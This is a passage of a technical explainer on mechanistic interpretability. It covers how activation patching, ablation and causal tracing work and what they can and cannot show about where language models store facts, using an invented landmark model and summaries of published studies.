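# What causal interventions on activation subspaces can and cannot show about where knowledge is stored in neural networks

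## Activations, subspaces and what it means to store a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a reasonably good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". It learned this fact during training, without a programmer entering it. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers, called weights, so that the network predicted its training text better.

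Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain behaviour like this from the computation inside the network. One of their main methods is the causal intervention, in which they run the model, overwrite part of its internal activity midway, and watch the output. Overwriting one small part may turn "Rome" into "Paris", but that is often not enough evidence to conclude that the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower there.

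### From "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris"

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that treats text as a row of positions. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, its embedding. Real models often break up a name like "Eiffel", but suppose here that each of the five words is one token. The five vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of the early work in this area used. At each position, each layer computes two updates and adds them on:

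new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the vector at any depth as the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. An experimenter who replaces the whole residual stream after layer 30 therefore replaces everything that thirty layers have added at once.

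Information passes from one position to another only through attention. Each layer has several parallel attention heads, and each head multiplies every position's vector by three separate weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the position "in", the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at every position up to and including "in", and divides by a fixed scaling factor. The softmax function (exponentiate each result, then divide by the total) turns these scores into shares that add up to one. If the score is 3 for "Tower" and 0 for the other four words, "Tower" gets a share of about 83 per cent and the others get about 4 per cent each. The head adds up the five values, weighted by their shares, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "in". The queries and keys therefore determine how much the head takes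 from each position, and the values determine what it takes. An intervention can produce the same new answer by changing either the shares or the values.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. One matrix expands the position's vector, a nonlinear function acts on the expanded entries, and a second matrix, the down-projection, shrinks the result to the original size. In GPT-2 Small, the vector goes from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back. The expanded entries affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

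*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced about 1,200 factual prompts through each of two models, GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and described three steps in recalling a fact. Early layers, mainly through their MLP updates, add information about the subject to the vector at its last token, here "Tower". Information from the relation words, "is in", moves to the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Tower".

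"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" reports that stopping the final position from attending to the subject, across a window of middle-to-upper layers, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the non-subject words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, at earlier layers. The paper also decodes the vector at the last subject token as if it came from the final layer, and examines the 50 top-scoring tokens. In the higher layers, close to half of these were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The averaged raw embeddings of the subject's tokens reached only about 4 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so the layers must have supplied most of the rest. The attention heads that extract the attribute often have mappings from subjects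 to attributes in their own weights, which complicates the usual picture that MLP layers store facts and attention moves them.

Newer work suggests that the loading step is even more complicated. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers the subject's vector has to pass through before LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can answer. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they let a chosen set of layers process Merkel's vector and gave the skipped layers vectors from a run about Bill Gates. For most facts, even after they had removed every layer they could from the set, it still contained several layers, often with gaps between them. Usually a second set, deeper and longer, also worked. There may therefore be no single answer to which layer retrieves a given fact.

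### What remains when the run ends

The queries, the 3,072 numbers inside the MLP layer and the residual stream are all activations. The model computes them for one input, and they are gone when the run ends. A different prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", produces different activations. The matrices are weights, which stay the same from run to run, so anything the model has learned about Paris before it receives a prompt must be in the weights.

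Activation experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about where a fact is stored. Suppose an intervention at the word "in", in layer 40, switches the answer. According to Geva and colleagues' account, attention heads may well have already fetched the attribute by then, so the experimenter has changed a copy on its way to the output. The vector there determines the output, but the weights of layer 40 may have had nothing to do with producing that vector.

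In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared evidence from activations with evidence from weights. They took a base Llama model and a version trained further to follow instructions, and looked for the attention heads and MLP neurons responsible for the difference. They copied each component's activations from the trained version into the base model in one test, and its weights in another. Copying activations mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while copying weights identified neurons in shallow layers, and the two rankings overlapped little. Disabling a few of the top heads from the activation ranking hurt performance sharply, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it, as one would expect if they gather and pass on a signal produced earlier. The task was following instructions about format, not recalling facts, and the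 method can only find weights that differ between two particular models, so the result may not apply to facts. Still, it makes it hard to assume that a component that matters during a run also holds the relevant weights.

### Directions, projections and null spaces

A layer's activation vector carries many kinds of information at once, so intervening on the whole layer is imprecise. Researchers look for subspaces because they commonly assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a feature along a line or plane in activation space. That line or plane need not align with any single neuron.

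In a layer with only two neurons, an activation is a point on a plane, such as (2, 1). A direction is an arrow of length one, such as v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the activation onto v is their dot product, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and it measures how far the activation extends along v. The multiples of v form a one-dimensional subspace. In a real model, where activations have thousands of dimensions, a subspace may have one dimension or a hundred.

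The matrix W = (0 1) turns this activation into a single number by multiplying the first entry by 0 and the second by 1, then adding the results. The activation (2, 1) gives 1, and so do (7, 1) and (−300, 1). The horizontal axis is the null space of W, so moving along it doesn't affect anything downstream that depends only on W's output. Real models have large null spaces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the down-projection of GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total.

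### Patching and ablation

Makelov and colleagues also use the Eiffel Tower to explain patching. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activation of some component. The experimenter then runs the model on a base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", overwrites that component's activation with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for the answer. Many studies also measure the shift in the logits, because a patch can move the model substantially towards "Paris" without changing its answer.

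To patch along a single direction v, the experimenter changes only the projection onto v:

patched = base + (v·source − v·base) v

With base (2, 1), source (7, 1) and the same v as before, the two projections are 2 and 5. The patch adds 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4), and gives (3.8, 3.4). The projection onto v is now 5, as in the source run, and the component perpendicular to v is unchanged. However, the second entry is now 3.4, although it was 1 in both runs. A patch along one direction can therefore produce an activation unlike anything in either run. For a larger subspace, the experimenter picks perpendicular unit directions that span it and adds up the changes along each.

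If v lies in the null space of W, the matrix that multiplies the activation, the patch has no effect. Multiplying the formula by W gives W·patched = W·base + (v·source − v·base) Wv, and Wv is zero.

Ablation takes information out where patching brings it in. The experimenter sets an activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. For one direction, setting the projection to zero means

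ablated = base − (v·base) v

which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). Ablation tests whether the model needs a piece of information on this input, and patching whether supplying a different value is enough to change the answer. The two can disagree. In a model with backup routes of the kind Hochman and colleagues found, the right answer may survive the removal of a part that the model normally relies on.

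### Three meanings of "localised"

Some of the disagreement over whether facts are localised comes from using the word in different senses. A fact is localised in the recoverable sense if a small classifier, called a probe, can be trained on one direction or a handful of neurons to give the correct answer on new prompts. It is localised in the causal sense if changing a few units during a run changes the answer in the expected way, which is what patching and ablation test. It is localised in the editable sense if altering a small set of weights replaces the fact, preferably in paraphrases too and without damaging related facts. In every sense, a claim that a fact is localised is incomplete unless the unit is specified, such as neurons or directions, because a single direction may involve every neuron in a layer.

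Information that can be recovered from a layer's activations does not necessarily affect the layer's output. For example, a direction in the null space of an MLP's down-projection might perfectly separate Eiffel Tower prompts from Colosseum prompts. A probe on the MLP activations would find this direction, but patching along it could not change the layer's output.

An effect on the answer also doesn't show that the patched values encode the fact. A patch might change the answer only by changing where a later head reads, in which case a probe on the patched values might find a place in the prompt and no trace of Paris. Barez and colleagues caution that a component with a strong causal effect may account for only a small part of how the model produces the answer. Success at one site is also weak evidence that the site is special until others have been tested. *Does Editing Provide Evidence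 for Localization?* reports that optimised interventions at randomly chosen attention heads did about as well as interventions at heads picked out by a localisation method.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers with the most causal effect on a fact are also the best layers for editing it, using 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in how well edits worked. Adding the results of causal tracing, a restoration test on activations, raised that to 94.8 per cent. The edits worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, so an edit's success at layer 6 is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Researchers have done least to test whether the units that are best for recovering a fact are also good places to edit it.

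### Rival readings of a successful patch

Suppose the Colosseum prompt now yields "Paris". Experimenters usually hope this shows that the patched subspace carried content, either the answer or the subject's identity. Even then, the subspace held a temporary copy and not the stored fact.

The subspace may instead have carried a routing signal, which determines what information later layers retrieve but does not contain that information. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) gives a clear example from looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. When the experimenters transplanted only the attention pattern from a source run into a base run, the model output the item from the base prompt at the position the new pattern selected in 71 to 78 per cent of cases.

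A positional signal is a routing signal whose value is a place or an order, such as "the second landmark". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes retrieval by position as the prevailing account of how models match items that a prompt pairs.

Alternatively, the effect may be an artefact, in which the patch activates a path that is inactive in normal runs. This happens in the two-neuron example if a later matrix W = (0 1) reads only the second entry, which is the same in the base and source runs. W outputs 1 in both runs, but 3.4 after the patch.

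## Stating the claim so that storage, routing and position predict different answers

The storage, routing and position readings all predict that a successful patch changes the answer. To choose between them, an experimenter needs prompts for which they predict different answers after the patch. An invented model whose workings are fixed in advance is the easiest place to see how to find such prompts, though real language models are much less tidy.

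### An invented landmark model

The invented model knows four landmarks, and its weights hold this table:

| Landmark | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | Paris | France |
| Colosseum | Rome | Italy |
| Parthenon | Athens | Greece |
| Big Ben | London | United Kingdom |

A prompt lists two landmarks and then asks for the city or country of the first or the second, for example "Eiffel Tower, Colosseum. The country of the first is". The model answers in four steps:

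1. It reads "first" or "second" and writes 1 or 2 into a subspace at the final token. This value is the pointer.
2. It goes to that place in the list and writes which landmark it finds there into another subspace. This value is the identity.
3. It finds the landmark's row in the table, takes the city or the country, depending on the question, and writes it into a third subspace. This value is the retrieved attribute.
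4. It outputs the retrieved attribute.

The table in the weights is the store, while the pointer, the identity and the retrieved attribute are activations. The pointer is a positional signal. The identity is content, but it serves only as a key when the model looks up the country, because the identity "Eiffel Tower" doesn't contain "France". The retrieved attribute is a copy of "France" from the table.

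### Three patches on four tests

The base prompt is the one above, with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum in the list and a question about which country the first is in. Without a patch, the model outputs "France".

The obvious source prompt has the same list as the base prompt and asks for the country of the second landmark. Patching in its pointer, 2, sends the model to the second landmark in the base list, the Colosseum, so the model answers Italy. Patching the identity inserts "Colosseum" directly, and the model looks up Italy. Patching the retrieved attribute inserts "Italy". All three patches give the same answer, so the experiment shows that each subspace affects the answer but not what any of them carries. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) makes the same point about patching in general, which can show that a site matters without showing what the site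 contains.

If the source prompt instead lists the Parthenon and Big Ben and asks for the country of the second, the pointer is again 2. Patching it makes the model select the second item in the base list and answer Italy. Patching either the identity, "Big Ben", or the retrieved attribute, "United Kingdom", gives the United Kingdom. Italy is a revealing answer because neither prompt would produce it without a patch. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked for a third answer of this kind when they tested for pointers in real models in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*.

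To separate the identity from the retrieved attribute, the experimenter can keep the saved source activations and change the base question to ask for the first landmark's city instead of its country. If the activations carry a pointer, the model should follow it to the Colosseum and answer Rome. If they carry the identity, it should take the city from Big Ben's row and answer London. If they carry the retrieved attribute, it should still answer the United Kingdom, because the source run had already looked up a country.

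In the last test, the experimenter saves the source activations, then changes the store by editing the weights so that Big Ben's row lists Norway as its country, and reruns the base prompt with the country question. Patching in the identity makes the model look up Big Ben in the edited table and answer Norway. Patching in the saved attribute still gives the United Kingdom, because the model copied it before the edit. Patching in the pointer gives Italy, because the Colosseum's row has not changed.

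| Source prompt | Base question | No patch | Pointer patched | Identity patched | Retrieved attribute patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, Colosseum; country of the second | Country of the first | France | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| Parthenon, Big Ben; country of the second | Country of the first | France | Italy | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| Parthenon, Big Ben; country of the second | City of the first | Paris | Rome | London | United Kingdom |
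| Parthenon, Big Ben; country of the second, saved before the edit | Country of the first, asked after the edit | France | Italy | Norway | United Kingdom |

In the last row, the experimenter runs the source prompt before the edit. If the source prompt ran after the edit, its retrieved attribute would also be Norway, and the test could no longer distinguish the copy from the key.

The city question separates the identity from a single retrieved attribute, but the edit is needed to separate it from a pair of attributes retrieved together. Suppose a slightly different model looks up Big Ben's city and country together, writes both into one subspace, and only then reads which of them the question asks for. Patching that subspace would give London for the city and the United Kingdom for the country, exactly as patching the identity would. This is realistic because Geva and colleagues found many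 words related to a subject at the subject's last token, before the model had extracted the answer. With the edit, patching the identity gives Norway, while patching the saved pair of attributes still gives the United Kingdom.

In a real model, the experimenter would first have to find the table, and an edit that changes the answer may override the original record without altering it.

### Choosing pairs on which the readings disagree

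The table above applies a general recipe. The experimenter writes down the procedure that the model supposedly follows, picks the quantity X that the subspace supposedly carries, and works out by hand what the procedure would answer if X came from the source prompt:

predicted answer = H(base, with X set to its value on the source)

Here H is the supposed procedure. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), defines a successful match this way and illustrates it with addition. The base is 17 + 25, which carries a 1 to the tens, and the source is 30 + 47, which carries nothing. If a subspace holds the carried digit, patching it from the source into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32, which is wrong for both sums.

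To distinguish X from a rival quantity Y, we need pairs of prompts for which the recipe gives different answers for the two. Both answers must also differ from the unpatched one, because a quantity whose predicted answer matches it can't be distinguished from a subspace with no effect.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart an equivalence class. It compares this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. After the first test in the table, the pointer, identity and retrieved-attribute hypotheses are all in one class. The second test separates the pointer from the other two, and the third separates the identity from the attribute. Running the first test on ten thousand pairs would give a very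 precise estimate of the effect but would not distinguish the three hypotheses.

Choosing prompt pairs deliberately works better than drawing them at random. The invented model accepts 48 prompts: twelve ordered lists of two landmarks, two positions to ask about, and two attributes. In half of all random pairs, both prompts ask about the same position, so patching the pointer changes nothing. In half of the others, the landmark that the source asks about is also in the base list, so patching the identity gives the same answer as either patching the pointer or not patching. In half of those that remain, both prompts ask for the same attribute, so patching the identity gives the same answer as patching the retrieved attribute. Only one pair in eight therefore distinguishes all four cases. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can also leave out crucial cases in their benchmark.

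He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, give direct evidence that the choice of prompt pairs matters. They trained two small language models, each made of modules that exchange messages, with the same design but different training data. The receiving module passes on another module's answer in one model and combines the message with facts from its own memory in the other. When they swapped in messages on ordinary pairs, where relaying and combining predict the same answer, the two models behaved identically. On pairs with three distinct predictions (one each for ignoring, relaying and combining the message), the first model gave the relayed answer in 511 of 512 cases and the second gave the combined answer in all 512. He and Wu selected the pairs from the facts in the prompts, before seeing any output, so they could not favour pairs that happened to suit one interpretation.

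One set of prompt pairs may not be enough to separate every explanation. *Mixing Mechanisms* uses its first set to separate three ways of finding an item in a list. On those pairs, a pointer to the answer word and the answer word itself predict the same output, so the paper adds a second set in which the source's answer does not occur in the base prompt.

### What a testable claim specifies

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets three requirements for a falsifiable claim about a model's internals: a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. "The model stores Big Ben's country in layer 20" meets at most the first. For patching experiments on facts, a claim needs at least the following.

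- The fact, as a subject, a relation and a value: Big Ben, country, United Kingdom. "Knowledge about Big Ben" is too loose, because a subspace may carry one attribute or all of them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test for this by patching from a prompt about Tokyo into prompts about Paris. A subspace that holds only the continent should turn "Europe" into "Asia" and leave the language as French. A subspace that holds the city's identity would fail the second half, because the language would change too.

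- The prompts, including their wording, how the experimenter paired them, and which pairs count. Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the model answers either prompt wrongly without a patch, while He and Wu keep them. Dropping them makes the results easier to interpret, but the claim then covers only prompts that the model already gets right.

- The site, meaning the component, the layer and the token position. A token position alone isn't enough, since the invented model writes its pointer, identity and retrieved attribute at the same token, one after another. Prakash and colleagues found a pointer and the answer it fetches at one token of a real model too, at different depths.

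- The size of the subspace, as a number of dimensions out of the total. A large subspace can carry several quantities at once, and one may hide another. If the experimenter patches the pointer and the identity together after the second step, the invented model answers United Kingdom, just as it does for the identity alone, because it has finished using the pointer.

- The expected output for every pair, under the claim and under each rival, together with the share of pairs that would count as success. The prompts do not fix this by themselves. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), the same prompt pairs serve two searches, one for a subspace that carries a position and one for a subspace that carries the word to copy, and only the expected outputs differ.

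With these in place, the claim about layer 20 might become: "After layer 20, at the final token, a ten-dimensional subspace out of 4,096 carries the identity of the landmark being asked about. When the source asks for Big Ben's country and the base asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower, patching the subspace gives London on at least 90 per cent of the listed wordings." If the answer is mostly Rome, the subspace carries a position. If it is mostly United Kingdom, the subspace carries an attribute that the model has already retrieved. If it stays Paris, the patch has missed whatever determines the answer. A mix of these answers would suggest that the subspace carries a mixture, so the experimenter should report the share of each answer, not only the one that the favoured claim predicts. The new claim no longer mentions storage, because no result of this test could support a claim about it.

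Even a claim as specific as this depends on assumptions that the predicted answers do not test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that authors should list such assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they checked had a section for this, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. They picked the ten by hand, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. A second audit covered thirty papers, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where few authors would list assumptions.

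One assumption they list for patching is that the patch does not work through a normally inactive path. If it did, the model could still answer London on every pair, and the identity claim would pass even though the assumption was false.

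## Choosing where to intervene, and whether to restore or remove

Experimenters rarely know in advance which layer and token to test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the whole residual stream vector at each layer and position, then moving on to single MLP layers and attention heads, and finally to the connections between them. For a 48-layer model and a ten-token prompt, the first sweep covers only 480 residual vectors.

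Patching some of these vectors produces the source prompt's answer no matter how the model computes it. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the final token's vector alone, so patching that vector always produces the source prompt's answer. At the bottom of the network, if the two prompts differ in a single token, patching that token's embedding is the same as running the source prompt. We can learn about the model only by patching at the layers and positions between these extremes.

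### Restoring and removing

Most experiments of this kind use a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt, which lacks some of the information needed for that answer. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in".

Restoring means patching an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether "Paris" comes back. This tests whether the clean value at that site is sufficient when the rest of the run is corrupted. Removing means ablating an activation in the clean run, or patching in its corrupted value, to see whether "Paris" disappears. This tests whether the clean value is necessary when the rest of the run is intact.

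Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not mirror images. Suppose that a component C reads from two earlier components, A and B:

| What C needs for the right answer | Restoring A alone | Removing A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer disappears |
| Either A or B | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still intact |

An experimenter who only removes will miss parts that have a backup, and one who only restores will miss parts that work jointly.

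Restoring and removing also give different results in their made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair by raising the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, removing the head's output, the neuron's output or either embedding destroys the answer, but only restoring the neuron's output brings it back. The neuron's clean value already reflects what the head did, so this result doesn't show that the neuron produces the answer alone. Similarly, restoring a vector at layer 20 may bring back an answer that the model retrieved at layer 5.

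The choice of corrupted prompt limits what either test can find. Patching can trace how the model handles the landmark if the Colosseum is changed to the Louvre, or how it selects the attribute if "in the city of" is changed to "in the country of". If the model has to name the country Angela Merkel leads in one prompt and the country Joe Biden leads in the other, patching can't reveal a component that only makes the answer a country, because that component behaves the same way in both runs.

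### What to put in place of the removed value

Removing an activation means replacing it with some other vector, and the replacement can itself disrupt the model. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every prompt. Its output carries no information about any particular prompt, but later layers may depend on that 10, so zero ablation could ruin the answer. Mean ablation would leave the output unchanged.

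Suppose a component outputs +5 for landmarks in Paris and −5 for landmarks in Rome. Its average over equal numbers of each is 0, a value it never takes in normal runs. Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value on a randomly chosen prompt, so the replacement is always realistic. But on a Paris prompt, the replacement will be −5 about half the time, which falsely indicates Rome. Adding random noise only partly obscures the original value.

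*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that activations should be replaced with values from other prompts, because zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that could really occur. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation made more components look necessary, so the extracted submodels had to be larger to perform well.

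Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage into deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, the insertion of information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the run. To isolate deletion as far as possible, they use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the model's predictions with the component set to a and its normal predictions

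This method replaces the activation with a constant, which carries no information about the individual prompt, so it deletes as much information as zero, mean or resample ablation. Any extra damage from those methods must therefore come from spoofing.

One study tested attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". It replaced each component's output with the constant that gave the lowest loss. For the median component, this loss was 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 per cent of that under resampling and 33 per cent of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the three standard methods on this task therefore did not come from removing information.

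The best constant agreed much more closely with a matched replacement, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names. The loss with the best constant was 89 per cent of the loss with the matched replacement. For facts, the equivalent is to swap the subject for another of the same type and leave the rest of the prompt alone. But a matched prompt isn't always easy to write, and it may leave some useful information in place because it shares most of its words with the original.

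### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt to locate facts by restoring activations is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. They used 1,000 facts that the model already knew, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they saved every activation. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0 per cent.
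2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of ordinary embeddings. They repeated this with ten noise samples per prompt. The average probability fell to 8.47 per cent.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean residual-stream vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue. They did this for every token and layer in turn.

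The score for each site is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(right answer, one vector restored) − P(right answer, corrupted)

Two groups of sites had large effects. One was at the final token in the last layers, which was expected because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. The average effect there peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15, nearly half of the 18.6 points lost to the noise.

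Meng and colleagues then asked whether the MLP layers or the attention layers were responsible. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs.

In a further test, they restored the residual vector but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers no longer helped much, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. This is better evidence of the MLP layers' role than the 6.6 points, because it shows that a vector restored at a low layer still needed processing by the MLP layers above it.

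From these results they hypothesised that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the retrieved information to the final token. The tracing experiment supports only part of this, because it changes activations, not the weights. Hase and colleagues also found that tracing results barely predict where edits work, which is a reason not to assume that the fact is stored where the tracing effect peaks.

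The averages also obscure exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". An experimenter who tested only the last token of these names would have found little effect.

### How the set-up shapes the peak

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP part of the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with noise, but it hardly stood out when they swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

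They suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as hiding the subject, and found some evidence of this in the task with Mary and John. Certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts they put 58 per cent of their attention on it. When the names were swapped, the heads kept this pattern with the roles reversed. With noise, they put 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that influence where they attend brought back the full effect after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

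A peak that appears with only one kind of corruption is weak evidence about how the model works on ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did.

Restoring several layers together also inflates the peak. For windows of three, five and ten MLP layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effects of restoring the same layers one by one. The result for a ten-layer window is therefore a joint effect of all ten layers, and plotting it at the middle layer makes the location look more precise than it is.

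Even the choice of token can depend on the measure. When the researchers swapped subjects and measured the probability of the right answer, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones. When they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, the ratio was 1.22. With noise instead of swapped subjects, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had less effect than the middle ones on the logit difference. The researchers recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Once corruption has pushed that answer's probability close to zero, it can't fall much further.

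### Other models and other wordings

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested whether the same site appears in masked diffusion models. These models start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, and each token can attend to every other token, including later ones. Park and Jo traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which generate text from left to right.

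All four models had a site at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, mainly in the MLP layers. The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Park and Jo divided each model's facts into three groups by confidence. Across these groups, restoration at the best layer recovered 65 to 86 per cent of the lost probability in Llama, compared with 17 to 31 per cent in LLaDA, and 69 to 77 per cent in Qwen, compared with 34 to 53 per cent in Dream. The gap remained when they compared facts that the paired models answered with equal confidence.

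They also tried removal in the diffusion models by setting the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token. Removal ranked the layers almost the same way as restoration, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. This agreement makes the general location more credible. However, both tests used ten-layer windows and neither used swapped subjects, so Zhang and Nanda's objections still apply.

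Park and Jo infer that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Alternatively, restoring a single position may repair less of the damage in these models because words before the subject can also attend to it and pick up the noise.

The peak can also move when only the wording changes. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts:

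| Prompt | Layer found by causal tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

In a similar test, the layer identified for the Space Needle fact shifted from 18 to 14. These are case studies, and Benz and colleagues note that the results tended to fall in the same broad region. Such shifts are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to name a single layer.

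The prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 processes each token without access to later ones, so its clean activations at those words are identical in the two runs. If both traces peaked at "Tower", as traces usually do, the model can't have retrieved the fact there at layer 16 in one run and layer 20 in the other. The shift would have to come from how the model uses the subject's vector when it processes the later words, or from the random noise. A paper that makes a claim about a layer should therefore report the spread of peaks over many wordings, and over several noise samples if the experiment uses noise.

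### Facts that the prompt supplies

The best position to intervene also depends on where the model gets the fact. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested facts that appear only in the prompt, such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", and started the answer with "Your dog's name is". The corrupted prompt changed only the name, to Rocky. Jumle restored activations from the Pepper run and measured how much of the logit difference between the two names came back.

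Restoring the vector at the position of "Pepper" gave full recovery until the late layers, while restoring the vector at "dog" in the question gave no recovery at any layer. The results were the same in two small Qwen models, though the experiment covered only seven facts.

Full recovery in the earliest layers was guaranteed because the prompts differ only in the name, but in the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, recovery did not drop sharply until layer 19. Until then, the information the model needed for the answer had not moved to the rest of the prompt. In the other model, Jumle also stopped the answer position from attending to particular words. Blocking "dog" did not reduce the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but blocking "Pepper" in the last five layers removed 59 per cent of it. The rest apparently reached the answer through other tokens.

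The zero at "dog" shows that this position held no usable copy of the name, but it may still have held a pointer to it. "Pepper" and "Rocky" appear in the same place in their prompts, so a pointer would have the same value in both runs, and patching it would change nothing. Jumle leaves this possibility open. To test it, an experimenter would have to move the name to a different place in one of the prompts.

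### Why removing an important part may do little

Another problem with removal tests is that later layers may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to the answer's logit with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers are recomputed.

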